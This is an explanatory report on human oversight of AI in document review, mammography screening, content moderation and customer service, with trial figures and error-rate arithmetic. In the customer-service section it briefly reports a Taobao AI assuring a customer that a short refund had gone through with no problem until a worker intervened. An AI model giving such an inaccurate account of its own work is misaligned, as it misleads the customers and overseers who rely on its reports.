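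Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in an order filed on July 1, 2026. The parties had agreed earlier in the case to disclose any use of technology-assisted review, and she held that LinkedIn had done so. To learn more about how LinkedIn searched, the subscribers had to show a specific deficiency. They pointed only to the size of the set under review, 204,444 documents, and she found that insufficient. Peck, who was the judge in Da Silva Moore and now writes for the law firm DLA Piper, calls the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance (*Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, 2026). However, the subscribers never challenged the use of AI itself, and the order does not bind other courts, as ComplexDiscovery notes in *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

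Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the ruling, arguing that a language model is just another engine in an established procedure. That argument supports using the same tests for both kinds of software, but it doesn't give the other side a way to see the results. The subscribers needed evidence of a deficiency to get the elusion rate, which would itself be the most direct evidence. Without it, they would have to find a document that LinkedIn should have handed over but didn't, perhaps from a former business partner.

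LinkedIn still has reasons to measure its misses. Its lawyers must also make a reasonable check before they certify what they hand over. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a court may demand records of the process or order further work if the other side produces strong evidence of a problem. They suggest that parties consider voluntarily disclosing their sampling method and overall results while keeping prompts and internal discussions private.

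The side requesting documents can also negotiate for the figures before the review starts. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts Schulte with James v. Cerebras Systems, where the parties agreed to share prompts, test results and elusion rates. They also agreed to let the requesting side sample what the producing side's filters excluded.

Access to that sample matters most when a company uses two filters in a row, as LinkedIn did. Judge Beeler allowed the keyword searches because the subscribers had not shown that the searches were too narrow, and she told the parties to discuss them further. If keyword searches caught 80% of relevant documents and the AI found 88% of those, the two filters together would find only about 70%. An elusion test of only the AI's discards would miss the larger loss, the 20% of relevant documents that the keyword searches had already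 removed.

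## Using AI as a second reader of screening images

In double reading, two people read every mammogram, although about 99 in 100 of the women screened have no cancer. Screening is therefore an obvious place to give some of the reading to an AI. Researchers have also compared ways of dividing the work between people and AI most thoroughly in screening, partly because many missed cancers surface within a few years and can then be counted.

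### Five places for the AI

Screening programs differ in which cases they send to arbitration. Of the two London centers that Warren and colleagues studied, one arbitrates only disagreements and the other arbitrates every case that either reader flags. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany, a suspicion from either reader is enough to trigger a conference of both readers and at least one head radiologist. An AI that raises many false suspicions therefore adds more work in some programs than in others.

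The AI can take five places in this process:

| Place for the AI | People who read a mammogram that looks normal to everyone | What happens if the AI is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one of the two readers | 1 | Arbitration, if the human reader disagrees |
| Stands in for the second reader only when it agrees with the first | 1 | A second person reads the case, as usual |
| Reads again after two people have cleared the woman | 2 | Senior readers review the case |
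| Sorts cases to one reader or two | 1 | Two people read the case |
| Clears low-risk cases | 0 | Two people read the case |

The workflows in the first two rows are similar but handle the AI's false flags differently. If the AI replaces a reader, a case that it alone flags goes straight to arbitration. If it only stands in, the case goes to a second person and reaches arbitration only when the two people disagree. An arbitration takes about as long as five ordinary reads, so a false flag adds much less work in the stand-in arrangement.

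The AI can also mark suspicious spots on the image for the reader. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* treats this as a separate strategy, but some trials combine the marks with sorting or clearing, which makes it hard to tell which part helped.

### Finding more cancers or saving more reads

GEMINI, the Scottish study, compared the most workflows. The AI ran in the background during routine double reading, and the readers did not see its results, so de Vries and colleagues could calculate what results each workflow would have produced for the same women. The table compares the main results with those of routine double reading, assuming that one person reviews each case the AI flags after two people have cleared it.

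| Workflow | Cancers found | Call-backs | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stands in whenever it agrees with the first reader | 1 fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI stands in only when both see nothing suspicious | Same | −12.2% | −37% |
| AI reads again after two people say no (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Primary workflow: AI stands in on all-clears and also reads again | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
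| Three variants of the primary workflow | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |

An AI that only replaces the second reader can't find a cancer that two people would have missed. If it flags a mammogram that the first reader cleared, a second person reads the image, as would have happened without the AI. The AI can only remove second reads, along with the false alarms that second readers would have raised. In the simulation, this spared about 59 women a call-back, and none of them had a cancer that routine reading had found.

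The extra read by AI led to the recall of 55 women whom two human readers had cleared, and 11 of them had cancer. This precision of 20% is close to the 22% of routine reading. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, so the AI prompted senior readers to look again at cases they or a colleague had dismissed.

The primary workflow combines both effects, so its call-back rate barely changes. About 59 women without a known cancer are no longer called back, but 55 others now are. A manager who looked only at the call-back rate would miss this change.

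The AI's extra flags equal about 6% of the reads in routine screening, so each arbiter after the first reduces the 31% saving by about six percentage points. The clinic used two or three arbiters during the study, which would reduce the saving to about 25% or 19%. The AI also couldn't read 10.4% of the examinations it received. If two people still read those, the saving across all women falls to about 28% with one arbiter and 17% with three.

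The workflow that saves the most reading is attractive for a service short of radiologists because it cuts reads by 44%, but it missed one of 106 cancers. The more cautious version, in which the AI replaces a human reader only for all-clear results, missed none. That difference of one cancer could easily be chance. By the rule of three, missing none of 106 is still consistent with a true miss rate of almost 3%.

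The three variants of the primary workflow may suit more services. They find nine or ten extra cancers instead of 11, call back fewer women than routine reading does, and save a few more reads. To choose among them, a service has to decide how much work one additional early diagnosis is worth, and it can't derive that from a threshold.

### What arbitration adds and takes away

Replacing one of two human readers with AI halves the ordinary reads people do but moves part of the work to arbitration. To measure how much, Warren and colleagues compared Google's AI as the second reader with the original two human readers for the same 45,602 women. The same 22 arbiters settled the cases from both arrangements, using the same process.

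| | Center that arbitrates only disagreements | Center that arbitrates every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Human reads before arbitration | 46,038 → 23,019 | 45,166 → 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 → 2,158 (+142%) | 2,558 → 3,125 (+22%) |
| Share of women whose case goes to arbitration | 3.9% → 9.4% | 11.3% → 13.8% |

The AI performed similarly at both centers, but human readers flagged more women at the center where every flag gets another look, so replacing one of them with the AI added fewer new cases to arbitrate there. The 142% increase at the other center is alarming mainly because it started from a low rate. Even with the AI, that center would arbitrate a smaller share of cases than the first did without it, but its manager would still have to find people for 1,267 more arbitrations.

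Warren and colleagues estimated the saving in reading time at 36% at one center and 44% at the other, counting each arbitration as five ordinary reads. But their own counts give savings of about 33% and 34% on that assumption. The saving would be smaller still if the calculation included the two human reads of each examination that the AI can't process.

Replacing the second reader with AI did not measurably reduce accuracy. After arbitration, a person plus the AI had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two people. The sensitivities are low because they are measured against every cancer found over 39 months, including interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a clear result, and cancers found at the next screening, three years later.

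The long follow-up also shows whether the AI could have brought some of those diagnoses forward. Before arbitration, it looked as though it could:

| | Interval cancers flagged | Interval cancers called back after arbitration | Next-round cancers flagged | Next-round cancers called back after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 15.4% | 5.9% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Person plus AI | 32.4% | 8.8% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

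A person and the AI together flagged more than twice as many of these later cancers as two people did, but most of that lead disappeared after arbitration. The arbiters, who could see which opinion came from the AI, overruled it for 93 women who had cancer. In 80 of these women, the cancer had originally been found only after the screening.

Some of those decisions were reasonable given what the arbiters could see. The AI draws boxes around suspicious areas, and the researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of the 84, the AI correctly flagged the woman but boxed only the wrong areas. An arbiter who finds nothing wrong in those areas has little reason to call her back. For another 20, one box was right but others were wrong. The software showed neither a score for each box nor the kind of abnormality it had detected.

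The AI also did not use earlier mammograms. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one on file, compared with about half of all the AI cases that went to arbitration. An arbiter who sees the same shadow on an image from three years earlier may judge it harmless, which is usually correct. In GEMINI, lack of change from an earlier image was the reason for more than half of the dismissals.

Telling arbiters to trust the AI more would lead to many unnecessary call-backs. If they had upheld the flags on these 93 women and the 2,307 false flags they also overruled, they would have called back 2,400 more women, of whom about 4% had cancer, compared with 20% of the women they did call back. Some of the 93 cancers might still have been missed at the clinic, because the AI's boxes would have directed the tests to the wrong area. Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should draw fewer unnecessary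 boxes, give each box a confidence score, and take earlier mammograms into account.

A similar loss could have gone undetected in GEMINI. Its senior readers dismissed most of the AI's extra flags, and without long follow-up nobody knows how many of those women had cancer. However, these readers were told to call women back even for subtle changes that might point to cancer, while the arbiters in London followed their normal practice.

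The retrospective part of *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows how far off a calculation can be if it stops before arbitration. It covered 115,973 women and used the same version of Google's AI. A person paired with the AI detected 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had detected. At services that arbitrate every flag, this works out to a 17.7% rise in the detection rate. But the researchers could count only the cases that would go to arbitration and couldn't predict the arbiters' decisions. In the study by Warren and colleagues, where real arbiters decided, the rate rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance.

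ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study, tested replacing one of two radiologists with an AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that this led to 4% more cancers found, and the true effect probably lies between no change and 9% more. A service that replaces one of two readers with an AI should therefore expect to save reading time and find about as many cancers as before.

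### Sorting cases to one reader or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious spots for them. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The trial randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading, so differences in outcome are unlikely to reflect differences between the women.

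Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the group without AI. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. Consensus meetings don't seem to have offset the reduction in readings. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that they were about equally common in the two groups, at 3.8% and 3.7%.

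The main worry about dropping a reader is that screening will miss more cancers, which then appear before the next screening as interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 105,915 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but could not establish that AI lowered the rate.

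Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the additional cancers found at screening, which would have raised it to about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening but only 0.2 fewer in the period afterward, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial can't yet distinguish between these cases.

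MASAI supports using the sorting and the marks together, because its radiologists had both. The trial didn't test the sorting alone. A service that bought the sorting without the marks might lose the extra detections, since a single reader would have neither a colleague nor the AI to point out what she missed.

### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

In AITIC, a Spanish trial, no radiologist read the low-risk cases. The AI scored each mammogram, and those scoring below 8 counted as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% among 31,301 women. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, and call-backs rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

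The time saved on reading follows almost directly from the threshold. The AI cleared about two-thirds of the examinations, and leaving those unread removes about two-thirds of the reads, regardless of how accurately the rest are read. The extra call-backs offset part of this saving. At the Norwegian rates that Hovda and colleagues used (a minute per read and an hour per call-back), the trial's arrangement would save about 660 hours of reading and add about 220 hours of examinations.

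*Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, describes applying both strategies to the same women, so two people also read every mammogram as usual. This protected the participants and gave the researchers human readings of the mammograms that the AI would have discarded. It also means that the radiologists never worked in a clinic where the AI had removed the low-risk mammograms from their workload.

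The higher detection rate is a net figure. It combines any cancers lost in the unread pile with those that radiologists found in the remaining third with the AI's help. A service that clears cases unread needs to know the loss separately, for the same reason that lawyers sample their discards. Simulations give some idea of its size:

- *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 study of 2,652 examinations, estimated that leaving low-scoring cases unread would save 47% of the work and discard 7% of the cancers that reading would have found. A more cautious threshold would save 17% and discard 1%.
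- Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian estimate of about 70% fewer human reads, with 2.7% of the cancers found at screening missed.

The studies used different images and different groups of women, so the Norwegian result may not be as large an improvement as it looks. It also leaves out interval cancers, so it can't show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists would miss.

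Simulations have been less reliable at predicting call-backs. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* cites one in which the AI cleared normal cases, called back suspicious ones and left the rest to radiologists. This arrangement cut the work by 62.6%, almost exactly as much as in AITIC, and reduced false positives by 25.1%, whereas call-backs in AITIC rose by about 15%. The arrangements aren't identical, but one likely reason for the different results is that the simulation reused radiologists' answers from ordinary screening. In AITIC, radiologists were reading the riskiest third of the cases with the AI's help, which may have made them more suspicious.

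The results also depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammograms, the Spanish arrangement found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the call-back rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays, neither rate changed much, although the workload fell by a similar amount. A clinic that switches to tomosynthesis might therefore keep the reduction in workload but lose the extra detections.

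### What live use can reveal

Simulations can estimate the number of reads well, since that requires only the AI's answers and a rule for using them. They are much less reliable for outcomes that depend on how people react. A simulation based on double reading has no data on how a radiologist behaves when she knows that nobody will read the case after her. She might look longer, or call back more women to be safe.

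They also lack test results for women who weren't called back. If the AI flags such a woman in old records, researchers can check whether she was later diagnosed with cancer, as Warren and colleagues did. But a cancer diagnosed three years later may not have been detectable at the time, even with further tests. GEMINI avoided this problem for its extra read by calling the women back, and found that 11 of the 55 had cancer.

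Live use can also expose a badly set threshold. When researchers ran Google's AI alongside routine screening, they had to replace a threshold chosen on older mammograms because it flagged too many women.

A randomized trial can usually test only one or two arrangements, while GEMINI compared 17. Trials are also slow. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026, and a vendor may have replaced its software more than once between those dates. Pooling trials doesn't solve these problems. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average 13% rise in detection across three prospective studies and then advises against using that average. AI replaced a reader in one study, sorted cases in another, and helped radiologists in the third, which took place in South Korea, where a single person reads each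 mammogram. A service should look for a trial of the arrangement it plans to use, even if another arrangement has better results.

British services will have to wait for evidence from their own clinics. A trial called EDITH has begun recruiting and is due to include 700,000 women over three years, according to Redacción Médica's *La IA afronta su mayor prueba mundial para detectar cáncer de mama* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

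## Having people check what the AI flags on online platforms

Posts that break a given rule are even rarer on a social network than cancers are in breast screening, perhaps one in 1,000. No company could hire enough people to read every post, so platforms have an AI scan them all, and moderators check some of the posts it flags.

### From upload to appeal

Suppose someone posts the earlier example, "You're dead on Saturday," on Facebook. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the European Union in the first half of 2025, software compares the post with a bank of items that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes it if it matches. An AI also scores how likely the post is to violate each policy. If the score is high enough, the platform removes the post before any employee sees it. At lower scores, the AI may leave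 the post alone, send it to a moderator, or demote it (show it to fewer people).

User reports also feed the moderators' queue. Meta's language models take posts out of the queue when they classify them as harmless with enough confidence, according to TechRound. A moderator who sees a post decides whether it stays up. If she removes it, she records which policy it broke, and Meta uses these labels to train the AI. The author can appeal a removal, and the person who reported the post can appeal a decision to leave it up. Whoever loses the appeal may be able to go to the Oversight Board or, in the EU, to an independent dispute body.

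Whether automation or a person decides to remove a post depends heavily on the policy involved. Automation accounted for 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU, but almost half of those removals were for spam, where its share was 99%. Its share was 94% for nudity, 49% for hateful conduct and only 11% for violence and incitement. If Facebook had removed the Saturday post, a person would probably have made the decision.

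A platform can also send a group of posts to human moderators without waiting for a better AI. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes an Instagram post with photographs of breast cancer symptoms. A nudity classifier removed it, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how well its software noticed such signals. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change sent moderators 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

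### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 0.1% of posts break a rule, and that the AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. Of a million posts, 1,000 are violations, and the AI flags 950 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless posts, or 9,990. Precision is

$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

so ten or eleven of every twelve flags are false. The assumed prevalence is realistic. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, and nudity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%. These are shares of what users view, so they largely leave out posts that Meta removed before anyone saw them.

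Automatic removal leaves moderators with a queue that has an even higher share of harmless posts. Suppose the platform automatically removes the 700 highest-scoring posts, and 665 of them are violations. Moderators receive the other 10,240 flags, of which only 285, or 2.8%, are violations. At 30 seconds per flag, reviewing them takes 85 hours, and a moderator sees a violation about every 18 minutes. Long runs of harmless posts also make the next violation easier to miss.

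If moderators are as accurate as the person in the invented queue, they find 85% of the 285 violations, or 242. They also wrongly remove 5% of the 9,955 harmless posts, or 498. Two-thirds of their removals are wrong, compared with 5% of the automatic ones. The AI's figure is lower because it handles the easy cases, so a manager can't conclude from this comparison that the AI has better judgment.

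A more sensitive AI would hardly help, because even perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 9.1%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would raise precision to 49%. A second model that checks the first one's flags can have a similar effect. If it clears 90% of the false flags and wrongly clears 5% of the true ones, the queue shrinks from 10,940 posts to about 1,900, but the platform misses 48 more violations. This is why a platform would want language models to clear its queues, although the calculation assumes that the second model does not share the first one's mistakes.

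The source of a flag also matters, because some people's flags are much more likely to identify real violations. Facebook acted on 19% of the about 654,000 notices it received from EU users alleging illegal content. It acted on 79% of the 401 notices from "trusted flaggers," which are expert organizations recognized by the EU. That count excludes another 339 trusted-flagger notices that led to no action because Meta could not tell whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram. If all of them concerned Facebook, the share would be 43%, still more than twice that of ordinary users.

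### Which flag to review first

When moderators can't get through the whole queue, its order decides which posts they see. Meta ranks posts by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by the likelihood of a violation. It doesn't publish a formula, but a simple version would multiply the three:

$$\text{priority} = \text{chance of a violation} \times \text{harm per view} \times \text{expected further views}$$

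With invented numbers, three posts might compare like this:

| Post | Chance of a violation | Harm per view | Expected views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link that looks like spam | 95% | 1 | 500 | 475 |
| "You're dead on Saturday" | 30% | 50 | 40 | 600 |
| Video of a beating, possibly staged | 20% | 5 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Ranking by the AI's confidence alone would put the posts in the opposite order. But the formula undervalues the threat, because if the writer means it, the danger to the other man doesn't depend on how many people read the post. A designer can add a fixed amount to the formula for harm outside the platform. If an attack counts as 1,000,000, a 30% chance of a real threat adds 300,000, and the post goes to the front of the queue.

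Ranking posts for review doesn't help when the AI fails to recognize a violation, because a post with an estimated chance of violation close to zero gets low priority even if the violation would be extremely severe. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a Polish post that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. Meta's automated systems missed the post's message, which depended on wordplay and an image of a curtain in the colors of the transgender flag. Moderators never label posts that the AI misses in this way, so it has few chances to learn from them.

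Demotion can limit the damage while the platform is unsure about a post. Facebook demoted about 285,000 violent or graphic posts in the EU, all automatically, and removed only 26,000. A demotion is easy to reverse, but it affects many posts that deserve a normal audience. Facebook lifted 59% of the demotions that users appealed.

### Meta replaces much of its human review

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a transition to language models "over the next few years," with less human review wherever automation was easy. The company moved faster than that suggests. In March 2026 it said it would cut back on the outside firms that supply moderators, which have included Accenture, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*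 (2026) summarizes a Financial Times story whose sources said that by June language models had taken over the half of human review requests mentioned earlier, and that Meta aimed to reach its 90% target for some types of content by the end of the year. The sources also said the change would help pay for Meta's AI investments, which Meta denies.

Meta says that a model must pass tests before it takes over, in which staff compare its answers with those of the most experienced reviewers. Meta's EU report also describes a trial for new automation. The software logs what it would have done to current posts, and people check the log before the software can act. Meta continues to monitor the software after launch.

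The published results are encouraging but hard to assess. One system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught, but nobody outside Meta can calculate its precision without knowing how many legitimate posts it blocked. Another found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The average improvement is the 13% mentioned earlier, which would reduce the share of removals that are wrong from, say, 10% to 8.7%.

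People will continue to write the policies, train and evaluate the models, refer cases to the police and make the most complex decisions. But they can make those decisions only if the complex cases are identified, and a model that is confidently wrong about a case won't identify it as complex.

Fewer moderators also means fewer new human decisions. According to heise, Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. If the model used for measurement misses the same slang as the model used for enforcement, violations containing that slang will stay up and the measured rate will be too low.

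### What platforms gain and what they risk

A single model can apply a rule more consistently than thousands of moderators in different offices, but it can also repeat one mistake across the whole platform. Late in 2025, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled wrongful removals. But engineers can correct such a fault everywhere at once, which is faster than retraining thousands of people.

Language coverage should improve as well. Meta's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. The size of the gain is unclear because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a number of languages. Wider coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the employees' complaints to the Guardian suggest. The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the wider coverage but warned about sarcasm, humor and coded language (Aswad, Carozza and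 colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

The strongest human argument for automation is that moderators spend their days looking at cruelty. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the writer Charles Arthur's complaint that critics object to the trauma when people moderate and to the lost jobs and accountability when AI does. Protecting moderators conflicts less with keeping jobs and accountability than this complaint suggests. In the example above, automatically removing the clearest cases spares moderators from seeing 665 of the 950 violations that the AI finds, while people still review the ambiguous posts. Automating the ambiguous posts too would save more money but give moderators comparatively little extra protection,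 since most of those posts are harmless.

Staff cuts can also weaken the review that remains. The Guardian article that Heer quotes reports "skeleton teams" at Meta, some of which lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's removals.

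The Oversight Board now has confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces a study that will lead to guidance for the industry and asks for comments on how to route posts, escalate them to people and audit the results. Other outsiders depend mostly on figures that the platforms choose and calculate themselves.

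### Accuracy figures that measure different things

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automation is. The main figures from Meta and TikTok look comparable at first:

| Platform and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, EU, January–June 2025 | 4.1% | Automated actions that Meta later reversed |
| Facebook, worldwide, July–September 2025 | Over 90% | Removals that were correct |
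| Instagram, worldwide, July–September 2025 | Over 87% | Removals that were correct |
| TikTok, EU, January–June 2025 | 99.2% | "Accuracy" of its moderation systems |
| TikTok, EU, July–December 2025 | 97.6% | Automated decisions confirmed as correct |

The first row counts only the mistakes that Meta reversed, so it doesn't show that 96% of Meta's automated actions are right. Meta cautions that some reversals don't correct errors and that some errors are never reversed. The next two rows give the precision of all removals, human and automated, and imply that about one in ten is wrong. Meta also states that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. The two figures are consistent because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

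Reversal rates vary widely by language. On Facebook, Meta reversed 23.1% of automated actions on Italian posts, 10.7% on English ones and 5.9% on Slovenian ones. The rates for all 24 languages in the report are above the overall rate of 4.1%, probably because the overall rate also covers Instagram and items with no identifiable language. The Slovenian rate may be low because Slovenian users appeal less often, so it doesn't prove that the AI understands Slovenian well.

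TikTok's reported accuracy is hard to reconcile with the number of items it restored. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.12% for the second half of 2024. In the same period, the platform restored almost 1.5 million items after users objected, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). TikTok removed 27.8 million items in the following half-year. If it removed about as many in the second half of 2024, an error rate of 0.88% would mean only about 245,000 mistakes. The restored items may include types of content that the accuracy figure leaves out, or TikTok may not count every restored item as a mistake.

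Comparisons over time are also unreliable. If TikTok didn't change what it measures, the fall in accuracy from 99.2% to the 97.6% that Social Media Today reports would mean that the error rate had tripled. TikTok's removals in the EU also rose from 27.8 million to about 104 million within a year. User growth can't explain that increase, so the newer total probably covers more kinds of content, such as comments.

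Platforms also moderate differently, which makes their error rates hard to compare. *Trading nuance for scale* analyzed 439 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms had submitted to an EU database. Most were automated, but practices varied considerably, and those of TikTok, YouTube and X were the most distinctive. A platform that automates only the removal of obvious spam can report a lower error rate than one that also automates decisions about hate speech, even if the first platform's AI is worse.

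### What appeals reveal about errors

Platforms often point to appeals as a safeguard, and successful appeals do identify individual mistakes. They are less useful for estimating how many mistakes there are. In the EU, Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 were:

| Reason for removal | Automated share | Appeals per 100 removals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27% |
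| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16% |
| All removals | 81% | 9 | 35% |

Some of these appeals concern earlier removals, so the rates are approximate. More than half of the nudity appeals succeed, which could have explanations other than automation being worse than people at judging nudity. On a second look, a reviewer may find it easier to decide whether a photograph breaks a nudity rule than whether a remark is bullying. Moderators may also hesitate to overrule a colleague.

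Facebook restored about 786,000 posts after appeals. If 10% of its 23.8 million removals were wrong, as its worldwide precision figure suggests, appeals corrected only a third of about 2.4 million wrongful removals. Some users don't notice a removal or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble, and others may struggle with the process. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't meet the requirements of the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

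Appeals become a weaker check if another AI model decides them. Human reviewers usually handled appeals at Meta, according to iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta promises that a person will make the final decision on disabled accounts but not on individual posts, although EU law doesn't allow platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. Suppose users appeal the removal of 100 posts that should have stayed up. A person might restore 80, while a model with the same blind spots as the first might restore 20. The reversal rate would fall by three-quarters, and the platform could present the drop as improved accuracy.

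Appeals Centre Europe independently reviews platforms' moderation decisions. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes about six platforms, mostly Facebook and Instagram. In the roughly 2,900 cases where it could examine the content, the center disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It decided another 7,378 cases in the user's favor by default because the platform had not supplied the content. People choose which cases to bring and tend to pick those they expect to win, so the 59% is not an error rate for moderation in general.

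The center overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up (70% when the post had been reported as hate speech). Facebook's internal appeals show the opposite pattern: 35% of appeals against removals succeeded, but only 10% of the 1.9 million appeals from people who had reported a post that stayed up. The two sets of cases differ too much to show which pattern is more accurate. Still, a platform that relied on its own appeals would conclude that it mostly errs by removing too much, while the center's cases suggest that it also leaves up many posts that break its rules.

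Even those cases involve posts that somebody reported. If all the members of a private group approve of a threat posted there, it may never lead to a report, let alone an appeal. To find such misses, the platform has to check posts that nobody flagged, as lawyers do with discarded documents. In the example of a million posts, the AI misses 50 violations among about 989,000 unflagged posts, so a random sample of 20,000 would contain about one. The platform would find more misses for the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. But a coded post like the Polish one may score near zero, so part of the sample has to come from the lowest-scoring posts.

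## Letting AI answer customers and a person take over

When a person takes over customer chats from an AI, they see only some of the cases, as with a first-pass filter, but the outcome also depends on when they see them. A wrongly discarded email is the same when a lawyer opens it as when the AI read it, whereas a support worker takes over a chat after the customer has already spent several minutes explaining a problem to software that couldn't solve it.

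### From first message to takeover

The best evidence on live handoffs comes from Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who had paid 653 for an order but was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem. After the customer objected, a worker took over, found that a service fee was missing from the refund request, and refunded the rest.

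At Taobao, an older, rule-based chatbot first tried to answer every inquiry. If it failed and the problem was a standard one, the chat went to the new AI, which used a language model and followed the same written procedures as the workers. Fewer than 10% of chats qualified for the new AI.

Each of these chats also had an assigned worker, who could watch it while handling others. Because workers couldn't watch everything, two algorithms also monitored the chats. One checked for requests beyond the AI's abilities and triggered what the paper calls a technical escalation. The other checked for signs of frustration or doubt and triggered an emotional escalation. Workers could also step in before either algorithm triggered an escalation.

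Frustration may be the harder of the two triggers to detect. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI that questions customers and routes them to the right help. Its handoffs had precision and sensitivity above 90%. But software that rated the conversations agreed with human raters only about 60% of the time on subjective qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with 76% to 92% on objective criteria. A support department should therefore test its emotional trigger separately against human judgments.

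Finally, the worker needs the history of the chat. According to survey data in *Customer Service Operations* (2026), customers prefer "warm" transfers, in which the first agent passes on the relevant information, and strongly dislike the more common "cold" ones, which make them start again. The handover should include what the customer wants, what the AI has checked, and anything it has promised, for which the company may be liable. Taobao's workers had an advantage because they were already assigned to the chat, so the customer did not have to join a new queue.

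### The Taobao experiment

In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. For two weeks, all the workers handled every chat themselves. For the next 17 days, one group of 302 supervised the AI on eligible chats and handled their other chats as before, while the other 345 continued without it. The two periods included 680,676 chats. The table shows how results changed for the workers with AI, relative to those without it.

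| | AI-eligible chats | Workers' other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 5.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
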